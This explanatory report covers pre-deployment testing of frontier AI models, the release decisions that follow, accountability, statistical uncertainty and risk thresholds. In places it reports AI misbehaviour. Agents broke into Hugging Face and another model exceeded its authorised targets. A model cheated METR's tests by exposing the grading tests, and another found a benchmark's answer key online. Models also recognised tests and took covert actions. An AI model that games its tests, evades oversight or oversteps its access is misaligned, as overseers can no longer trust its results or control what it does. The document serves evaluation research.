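# How Pre-Deployment Tests of AI Systems Inform Release Decisions and Who Answers for Them

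## How a test result reaches a release decision

A pre-deployment evaluation is any test of an AI system before its public release that helps inform whether and how to release it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run these tests on their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. They mostly test whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack, and whether it could do damage acting on its own. The tests yield scores, transcripts and expert opinions. To reach a release decision, somebody must still judge how much risk the results imply, choose protections, and accept whatever risk remains.

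Most of the rules for turning test results into release decisions began as company policy. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which tests it runs, which thresholds apply and what follows when a model crosses one. Anthropic published the first on September 19, 2023, and OpenAI followed on December 18, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policies. Anthropic's original version included a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks. Four more joined later, and METR, a research organisation that also tests models, counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*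 (2025). Those commitments were voluntary. Binding duties followed from 2025, when the European Union's AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models and California passed Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Companies are still revising their frameworks. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

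### One model, from finished training to release

Suppose a company has just finished training a model called Alder. Company staff and outside specialists have already written out the ways a model might contribute to severe harm, which developers call threat modelling. For each of these, they have set a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards or withhold the model. One of Alder's thresholds, which borrows its wording from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons.

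The assessment team acts first. Most developers keep this team separate from the people who build the model, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body whose members include the leading developers. The team runs capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. It usually reduces or removes the model's safeguards for these tests, because a refusal would hide the ability the team wants to measure. Much of the work goes into elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, extra training or computing time. If the testers don't do this, a determined user may later get more out of Alder than they did.

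The team starts with the cheap tests. A relative assessment compares Alder's scores on standard question sets with those of an older model that the company already considers safe. It takes days, and if Alder scored consistently lower, the team would normally need no further tests. Alder scores higher, so the team runs a bottleneck assessment, which tests whether the model supplies a particular skill, such as laboratory technique, whose absence experts believe holds would-be attackers back. This takes a few days to a couple of weeks, and Alder gives good laboratory advice. The company then pays for a threat simulation, in which novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the core steps of making a weapon, some with Alder's help and some with ordinary online resources. Suppose 30 of 100 succeed with Alder and 18 of 100 without it.

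That gap of 12 percentage points may overstate the danger. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a study of this kind removes obstacles a real attacker would face, since it gives participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials. The gap may also understate the danger, because the trial covers one scenario and a slightly different one could expose abilities that this one missed.

The company then compares the result with its threshold. The threshold is written in words, so whether 12 points counts as "significantly" helping is a matter of judgement. The company could instead set a risk threshold, a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, but it would then have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed outside a study. The review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that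 current practice relies on capability thresholds, and that developers often leave out a safety margin, the distance a developer keeps below a threshold to allow for errors in testing and later gains in ability.

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2026, when preliminary tests neither established nor ruled out that its Astra model had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. That level covers models that can, with little or no human guidance, find unknown flaws in secure systems or attack well-protected targets. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, before making a final classification, OpenAI tightened its security controls, paused any Astra work that did not meet them, and said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before deployment. The company behind Alder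 similarly proceeds as though its model had crossed the threshold.

The work now passes to a safeguards team, which trains Alder to refuse dangerous requests, adds classifiers (smaller models that screen inputs and outputs), restricts sensitive functions to vetted users and sets up monitoring for misuse. The team then commissions safeguard evaluations, which test how well these protections prevent harmful use. Red-teamers, people the company asks to attack its system, look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that trick a model into answering what it should refuse. They will probably find some. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies. When the remaining risk looks too high, the team adds protections and tests again until the risk is acceptable or the company halts the release.

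This loop doesn't necessarily lower the original score, so Alder may still be able to do everything it did in the simulation. The company now claims that outsiders can't readily get it to do so, and that claim rests only on the second set of tests.

Both teams hand their findings to the people who will decide. The file may include a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. At OpenAI, internal safety leaders on the Safety Advisory Group review the safeguards and can recommend deployment, further evaluation or stronger protections. But OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves the final decision to the company's leadership. In Alder's case, the safety group asks for one more round of red-teaming and then recommends deployment, and the chief executive approves the release.

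The company publishes a system card with the release, reporting the model's tests and safeguards. A risk report, by contrast, is a developer's periodic written assessment of the risks from all its models, including those in internal use. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months, whether or not a new model has come out, and to adding an internal model when it judges that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. After release, the company monitors how people use Alder and applies what it learns when assessing the next model.

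Real cases are messier than Alder's. Developers run some evaluations in parallel, repeat others, and sometimes begin a limited release while detailed testing continues.

### Release as a range of options

Besides withholding a model or letting anyone download it, the chief executive could choose among several intermediate arrangements, which differ mainly in how much control the developer keeps.

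| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | Research and testing staff only | Everything |
| Internal use | Employees, for practical work | Permissions, monitoring and access |
| Trusted partners | Chosen testers or customers | Access, partner by partner |
| Limited features | A wider public, with some abilities capped or switched off | The limits, in either direction |
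| Public access | Anyone who signs up, through the company's servers | Filters, user accounts, and whether the service runs at all |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Nothing in copies that people already hold |

In a staged release, the developer moves along this range by first releasing the model to a limited group or with some abilities restricted, then widening access as evidence accumulates. This approach is appealing when the tests leave doubts, but the Frontier Model Forum cautions that being able to modify a deployment quickly helps mostly with risks that grow gradually, and much less with sudden, severe harm that comes without warning.

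Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often comes well before public release, so Alder's engineers may have been working with the model for weeks before anyone signed anything. Misuse by people with few resources generally becomes a serious concern only once access is wide. But a model that takes unexpected actions on its own, or one that a hostile state would want to steal, can cause harm even if no customer ever uses it. Ziosi and colleagues observe that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal deployment than about how they decide on public release. OpenAI has since described its own procedure in some detail in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. The post cites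 GPT-6.1 Astra as a model that OpenAI has held back because it needs more time to meet the company's safety standards.

Open weights are the only release option that a developer cannot reverse. A model's weights are the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. The developer can withdraw the official download but cannot recall copies, and the files do not include the classifiers, account bans and monitoring that protected the hosted version. The model keeps the refusals that the developer trained into it, but these are fragile. Even methods designed to remove harmful abilities outright tend to fail when users retrain the model to restore them, according to the research that Ziosi and colleagues review. A company considering open weights should therefore rely most on the capability evaluation without safeguards, since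 it comes closest to testing what strangers will eventually have. For Alder, the successful red-teaming round that justified public access would provide very little support for releasing the weights.

### Four questions of accountability

Accountability means that an identified person or body must justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. For a model release, it depends on who decides, what evidence they use, whom they must answer to, and what happens if they are wrong.

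Everyone at Alder knows that the chief executive made the decision. The Frontier Model Forum recommends making clear who decides, because when responsibility is spread across many teams, nobody may end up responsible. It describes decision-makers who have the authority to stop a deployment and who formally accept the remaining risk. Anthropic's policy names the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer as its two decision-makers.

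Test scores alone may not explain a release decision, because decision-makers also consider other evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists model evaluations alongside outside research, market analyses, expert consultation, experience with models already on the market and investigations of serious incidents. Decision-makers also have to weigh several dangers together, but Ziosi and colleagues find that company frameworks tend to treat each risk separately, with little or no guidance on how to decide whether the total risk is acceptable.

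The value of an explanation depends largely on whether its audience can object in time. Under Anthropic's policy, the two officials ordinarily approve a risk report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body within the company's governance. The board and the trust must give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase of work towards embedded evaluation, in which outside assessors work inside a developer with access close to that of its own staff. Depending on the task, these organisations may see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026). Such access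 lets assessors dispute the company's reasoning but doesn't by itself give them the power to stop a release.

Company documents are weakest on the consequences of non-compliance. Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary and promises to investigate reports of non-compliance and take proportionate corrective action, which largely leaves the company to correct itself. Courts and regulators can go further. California sued OpenAI in the same month as the company's agreements. The state's attorney general cited a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and alleged that it was one of 80 showing a "loss of control", ITPro reported. The allegations concern the company's conduct well beyond any single release decision.

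Suppose that Alder's system card reports only the simulation result, 30 successes against 18. A reader would not learn who judged that gap tolerable, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, or whether they tested the version that customers received. The reader also would not learn whether anyone had the standing to object, or what the chief executive stands to lose if the judgement was mistaken. Even the release decision could not be inferred from the result, because some developers treat a crossed threshold as a reason to stop, while others treat it as a trigger for extra protections. Two companies could therefore publish identical figures and follow their own rules, yet one could withhold its model while the other released it.

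## What pre-deployment tests show and how uncertain they are

In Alder's trial, 30 of 100 novices succeeded with the model and 18 of 100 succeeded without it. If the company repeated the trial with 200 new people, it would probably get a different gap, because novices differ in laboratory skill and chance decides which group they join. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-point gap is roughly 0 to 24 points. (About 95 of every 100 intervals calculated this way contain the true value.) The result is therefore consistent with anything from a model that barely helps to one that more than doubles a novice's chance of success.

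This kind of error is the easiest to calculate. Testers can also fail to bring out a model's full ability, run out of hard enough tasks, or measure a skill that matters less in the world than in the test. And the model may behave differently with testers than with customers.

### How testers build a dangerous-capability test

Testers start from a threat scenario, which describes who might cause harm, what resources they have and which steps they must complete. They then choose tasks that stand in for those steps. For cyberattacks, a common task is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, began by adapting public challenges. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these puzzles were simpler than real attacks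 and poorly represented the monitoring that defenders use. The institute therefore now also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into through many connected steps.

One of these ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of a corporate network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by AISI in April 2026, estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. The scenario assumes that the attacker already has network access and that nobody is actively defending the network.

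How hard testers should push a model during elicitation depends on whom they are worried about. A well-funded group might strip out the model's refusals, while a less capable one would rely on known jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to sort failures by cause. A failure caused by a clumsy prompt or a broken tool is easy to fix, so it is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability.

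A model's score also depends on how much computing the testers allow. AISI limited each attempt on The Last Ones to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so a lower limit would have reduced its score.

Testers repeat each task because a model's output varies for the same input. They also have to decide what counts as success. On a cyber range, they can record whether the model finished or count the steps it completed. Counting steps distinguishes a model that failed at the last step from one that failed at the second.

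Finally, testers need something to compare the score with, usually an earlier model or human performance. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its narrower cyber tasks and used expert estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). Different experts might have been faster or slower. The Frontier Model Forum says human baselines also depend on the time, incentives and outside resources testers give participants.

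### What a few runs can establish

Suppose testers run a dangerous task 60 times and the model never completes it. If its true success rate were 5%, the chance of 60 straight failures would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. Success rates above 5% are therefore hard to reconcile with the result, and the exact 95% upper bound is 4.9%. Dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same bound. Lowering the bound below 1% would take about 300 runs without a success, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000. These differences matter when an attacker can retry easily, since a 5% success rate would yield about 50 successes in a thousand attempts.

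A reported rate of zero is hard to interpret without knowing the number of runs. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases. If Astra was tested on 20 cases, its true rate could still be as high as 14%, whereas with 300 cases the upper limit would be about 1%. Either would be a large improvement on 48%, but the difference would matter to a company deciding whether to run thousands of copies of the model.

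The same arithmetic applies to the range The Last Ones. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, AISI had received a newer checkpoint (a version of the same model saved later in its development) and reported 6 successes in 10 attempts. The exact 95% confidence intervals for the success rates are about 7% to 65% for the first version and 26% to 88% for the second.

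Those intervals overlap heavily, but that doesn't prove the two versions were equally capable. If they were, nine successes in 20 runs would split at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time. Better evidence of improvement comes from a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The April version never completed it, while the newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. A company that had based its decision on the April version would have been relying on an outdated estimate within weeks.

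Small samples can also change a decision even when the model stays the same. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of 10 attempts, while the institute's May post reported three completions. A company with a limit of 25% would have found the model below the limit using the first figure and above it using the second.

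One genuine success shows that a model can do the task under the test's conditions, but repeated failures don't show that it can't, because a better prompt or a larger budget might have worked. Even the statistical bound assumes that the runs are independent and that future users will work under similar conditions. A model that fails sixty times with one weak set of tools could still have a high success rate with better ones.

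### Scoring choices and test ceilings

METR (2026) ran into a different problem when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains as how long people take to complete tasks that a model finishes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person two hours, however long the model runs.

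Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same test software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

METR's standard rule counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, so the choice of rule alone changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20. The evaluation was especially sensitive to this choice because only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were designed to take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder,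 and discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative tasks.

None of these rules gives the number that METR wanted. A model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so scoring the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Scoring it as a success credits the model with a skill that the task was not meant to measure. METR concluded that none of its estimates was robust. It still judged that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but it based that judgement mainly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, rather than on its own headline measurement.

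Even when a model does not game a test, passing nearly every task establishes only a lower bound on its ability. AISI has only six narrow cyber tasks that take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The institute limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens because success rates without the limit are too high to calculate a time horizon, though it knows that the limit understates what current models can do.

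Harder tests may not stay useful for long either. AISI spent five months building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100% for its success rate. Twelve runs were enough to show that the model could do the task, but its perfect score left little room to measure further improvement on Zero Energy.

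### From ability to harm

AISI called its Zero Energy findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, larger budgets or human guidance could improve on them, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That reasonably describes the models' ability on this range, but their success against real companies could be lower, because several features of the range helped the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that these included the absence of human defenders, a set of Windows protections that the institute turned off for technical reasons, and a router error that gave the models a better starting position than intended.

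On the other hand, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that the simulated network, Zero Energy, may be more secure than many live business networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

Readers need to check what "hardened" means in each test. In September 2026 the security company Irregular found, in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, that the model had not managed to attack "fully hardened targets". By December, AISI reported that the same model had solved its hardened range in every completed run. Both results may be right, because the two organisations ran different tests against different defences, but a decision maker who saw only the summaries could reasonably think that they conflicted.

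In biology, the gap between knowing and doing is wider, since somebody has to carry out the model's advice by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of objectives, but no instructions. Both groups could use ordinary online resources, and one could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

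The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference was far from statistically significant, but this result alone doesn't show that the models didn't help.

The trial cannot support that conclusion. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, but its 95% interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting novices' success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. So few people finished that a trial with these completion rates would have detected a true doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

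The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect, although the estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored. These results suggest a modest benefit, but the researchers chose the pooled analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a positive result on the original outcome would have been.

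Hong and colleagues suggest reasons why models that do well on biology questions helped novices so little. Beginners may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. By contrast, AISI found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write feasible plans for recreating a virus when they had AI, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Writing a plan removes one obstacle, but Hong's participants also had to make their experiments work.

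The trial ran from June to August 2025 and used models that are now well over a year old. Its authors warn against using it to estimate worst-case risk, and it can't show that a model released in December 2026 is safe. It is more useful for planning a new trial, because it shows how much that trial would need to detect and how easily its designers could overestimate how many participants will finish.

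### Testing with and without safeguards

Like Hong's team, AISI turns off safety classifiers in its cyber tests, so the configurations that it examines are not the ones on sale.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should publish results from tests both with and without safeguards. The authors work at FAR.AI, a research organisation, and "pre-mitigation" is their term for a model without safeguards. Neither result is enough by itself. As with Alder, refusals can conceal a dangerous ability, while a model that answers every request may know too little to be of use. The authors set out four combinations:

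| Test without safeguards | Test with safeguards | What the pair would support |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | The model refuses reliably | Hosted release, and probably open weights |
| No dangerous ability found | The model often complies | Release may be safe, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model |
| Dangerous ability found | The model refuses reliably | Restricted hosted access, without open weights |
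| Dangerous ability found | The model often complies | No release until the safeguards improve |

FAR.AI tested four models from 2024 for both dangerous knowledge and compliance with dangerous requests. It had no access to versions without safeguards, so it estimated knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were mild enough not to trigger refusals. To measure compliance, it rewrote questions from the same set as open requests and kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe. Knowledge scores alone would have made OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o look alike. Both answered 70% to 75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with no more than 15%.

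The demonstration is only a rough one. It used cut-offs of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, and a shorter version of the paper, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), describes both as arbitrary. Raising the knowledge cut-off to 80% would have made every model's knowledge acceptable. The sample was also only 39 questions, so a compliance rate of 15% has a 95% interval that reaches about 30%, well above the 20% cut-off.

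Bowen and colleagues argue for testing a model's refusals even when its lack of dangerous abilities could justify release on its own. The results show whether the same safeguards would be adequate for the next model, which may be more dangerous. That is a good reason to run the refusal tests, but a weaker reason to delay a harmless model until they're finished. Creating a version that refuses nothing also carries a risk, because it would be worth stealing. Bowen and colleagues think strict security can manage this risk.

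### When a model recognises the test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would elsewhere. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that this isn't always so. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, while working on a web-research test called BrowseComp, had guessed which test it was taking, found the answer key online and used it. In a separate study, Anthropic found signs of test recognition in its model's internal activity in about 26% of problems from one coding test and in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

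Recognising a test need not change a model's behaviour, but it did in a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research. The researchers tested models for covert actions, such as hiding information from the people overseeing them. Covert actions became more common when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and rarer when they introduced such reasoning. Some of the good behaviour in the standard test therefore depended on cues that might be missing in ordinary use.

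Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in conditions that resemble deployment. They prove that an average across both kinds of condition cannot reveal this difference. For example, a model that always performs the behaviour in test-like conditions and never in deployment-like ones averages 50% over equal numbers of each, and so does a model that performs it half the time in both. The differential is 100 percentage points for the first model and zero for the second. Running more trials will not separate the two averages, so testers have to measure the rate in each condition separately.

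The proof itself is simple, and it doesn't show that any particular model behaves differently in deployment. Its practical value lies in sorting the claims that a company might make:

- A claim that a model *can* do something survives, because the testers saw it happen.
- A claim about how *often* it does something in use becomes weaker once the two conditions are known to differ.
- A claim that a harmful behaviour stays *below a limit* may turn out to be false. In the authors' hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of tests and the company claims a rate of no more than 10% in deployment. If testing suppresses the behaviour by 20 points, the deployment rate is 25%.
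- When nobody can estimate the difference, the claim should stay provisional, with a note of what evidence would settle it.

By this standard, the Zero Energy result is fairly secure as a claim about what GPT-6.2 Astra can do. The 0% rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra going beyond an authorised target is less certain, because a model might suppress this kind of behaviour if it recognised a test. Astra may not have done so, but the figure describes only the test conditions until somebody measures the same behaviour in a setting closer to ordinary use.

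That measurement can be difficult. Testers must build a realistic version of the task, check that it differs from the test only in the relevant cues, and repeat the comparison across several kinds of use. Some tasks have no realistic version. Developers could also train a model, even unintentionally, to stop mentioning that it recognises tests without changing how it responds to them. METR raises a related concern. Sol reasoned about its test environment and showed its bad habits fairly openly, but if future models showed far fewer such habits, METR could become more worried, because they might have learned to evade detection. Testing a finished model from outside could not settle whether it had, and METR thinks that finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

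### What a usable result states

AISI sets a good example by stating the conditions behind its time horizon estimates. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's test suite. A decision maker can then see which changes would make the 16-minute figure no longer apply.

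The same approach would turn "GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy" into something closer to the following, using the details reported by Help Net Security and Engadget:

| What to state | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| The claim | The model can gain administrative control of this network's research systems without human help |
| The version tested | Cyber safeguards disabled |
| The effort allowed | Median run of 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, costing $168 |
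| The result and its interval | 12 successes in 12 runs; about 74% to 100% |
| The comparison | GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time |
| What made the task easier | No human defenders, some protections off, a router error |
| What may have held the model back | Limited tools and budget, no human guidance |
| What the test did not cover | Help for a human attacker, evasion of a security team, the safeguards on the public version |

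Testers should also report any runs they left out. GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model, solved Zero Energy in every run it completed, which could exclude one unfinished run or many. Testers should set the scoring rules and any pass mark in advance, since METR's three estimates show how much room there is to choose afterwards. If a rule has to change, they can follow Hong and colleagues, who lowered the threshold for virus production after their trial had ended but before they knew which participants had used AI, and disclosed the change.

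With this information, the people responsible for a release can judge how large a safety margin the result requires. They also need to know how long the result will stay useful. The Frontier Model Forum suggests treating some assessments as valid only for a limited time, because users often find better ways to draw out a model's abilities soon after its release. If the developer is still training the model, as happened between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints, the result may need replacing before release.

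## Thresholds and decision rules under uncertainty

In Alder's trial, the estimated gap was 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 24. To act on that result, the company needs a rule, set in advance, for how large a gap matters, how sure it must be that the gap is that large, and what it will do in response.

Suppose Alder has set its limit at 10 points. Whether the same data put it over that limit depends on the burden of proof. If Alder must strengthen safeguards unless it can show that the true gap is smaller than 10 points, it has crossed the threshold, because the gap could be as large as 24. If it must act only once the evidence shows a gap larger than 10 points, it hasn't crossed the threshold, because the gap could be close to zero.

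### Limits on ability and limits on harm

To apply a capability threshold, a company needs test results and a judgement about whether they match the ability described. A risk threshold requires much more. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, set out the inputs in a formula that they apply to each type of attack:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

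A model's contribution to expected harm is the difference between expected harm with the model and without it. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at some kind of cyberattack, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, expected harm is $20 million a year. If a new model raises attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, expected harm rises to $45 million, so the model adds $25 million. Anterola and colleagues then adjust for how the developer releases the model. If vetting customers cuts the added harm to a fifth, the model adds $5 million, and if releasing the weights openly doubles the added harm, the model adds $50 million. The model would get the same score on a capability evaluation in all three cases.

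The chance of success is hard to estimate because most attacks have several steps that must all work. With five steps and a 50% chance at each, an attacker succeeds about 3% of the time. If a model raises the chance at each step to 60%, that rises to almost 8%. Modest help at every step can therefore more than double the overall success rate, and a test of any single step would miss this.

Companies mostly use capability thresholds because they can't yet estimate these inputs well. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks it compared. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that there are few past incidents to learn from, and that companies know what their models can do while governments know more about who might want to misuse them.

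Anterola and colleagues' own attempt shows how large the gaps are. For cybercrime, they start by estimating global damage at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion. They describe their other inputs, including success rates and the effect of different release conditions, as illustrative values they chose themselves. For biological weapons, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support any numerical limit.

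Still, leaving risk out of thresholds has significant drawbacks. Koessler and colleagues observe that developers tend to ask whether an ability *could* lead to large-scale harm and pay less attention to how likely that is. This can make a threshold too lenient, or too strict, for instance when few attackers have the means to use the ability. Abilities in biology and hacking also have no common unit, so nobody can check whether a company tolerates more risk in one field than in the other.

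OpenAI has set only part of a risk threshold. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but doesn't give the highest probability of such harm that the company would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades these policies, gave OpenAI 16% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because the framework doesn't explicitly connect its capability thresholds to its definition of severe harm. OpenAI has since said in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it estimates the severity and probability of several risks, but its account of how it accepts risk still contains no maximum.

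Koessler and colleagues recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model how a capability could lead to harm, and set its capability threshold where the estimated risk would become too high. Day-to-day decisions would still rely mainly on capability tests. This seems the best use of weak risk estimates, because outsiders can at least dispute a rough figure. Companies would still be tempted to underestimate the risk, which Koessler and colleagues count among the main drawbacks of risk thresholds.

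### Three thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each set a threshold for roughly the same danger. OpenAI's comes from its 2025 framework, which the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting. Anthropic's 2026 policy keeps the previous version's description of the ability, which METR recorded. Google DeepMind's threshold comes from version 3.0 of its framework, published in September 2025.

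| Developer | The threshold | Point of comparison | The action |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | The model gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 | Strong security controls, plus safeguards against misuse before external release |
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use such weapons | None in the wording METR recorded | Under the policy in force until February 2026, stronger protection against theft and against weapons-related misuse |
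| Google DeepMind ("uplift level 1") | The model helps actors with low to medium resources in a way that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI | Mitigations, and a safety case that an internal body must approve before general release |

Alder's 12-point gap doesn't clearly show whether the model crossed any of these thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to decide whether the gap was "meaningful" or "significant". If Alder's comparison group could use older chatbots, the trial would understate the gap relevant to OpenAI's threshold, which compares the model with the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind would also have to estimate how much harm the extra successes would cause. Anterola and colleagues find a similar mismatch in cybersecurity, where a model could reach OpenAI's High level, defined by an ability, without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold, defined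 by an outcome.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a second, stricter level called Critical. When a model reaches it, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. On September 1, 2026, after further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it set out stronger safeguards for the model's release. Even a model that reaches this threshold can therefore be released, but only with protections.

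### A worked decision

A simple calculation shows how a test result should affect the choice of safeguards. Suppose that a model passes a test that misses 30% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and that 10% of models like it are dangerous.

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous, and 30 of these pass the test. Of the 900 safe models, 810 pass. So 30 of the 840 models that pass are dangerous. Passing the test lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 3.6%, but doesn't rule it out.

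Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards causes a loss of 100 units, and that adding safeguards prevents all of it but causes a loss of 2 units. Safeguards are then worth adding when the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 2%, because the expected loss without them is more than 2 units. If that chance is 3.6% after the model passes the test, the company should still add them. With a better test that misses only 10% of dangerous models, the chance after a pass falls to 1.2%, and safeguards are no longer worth adding.

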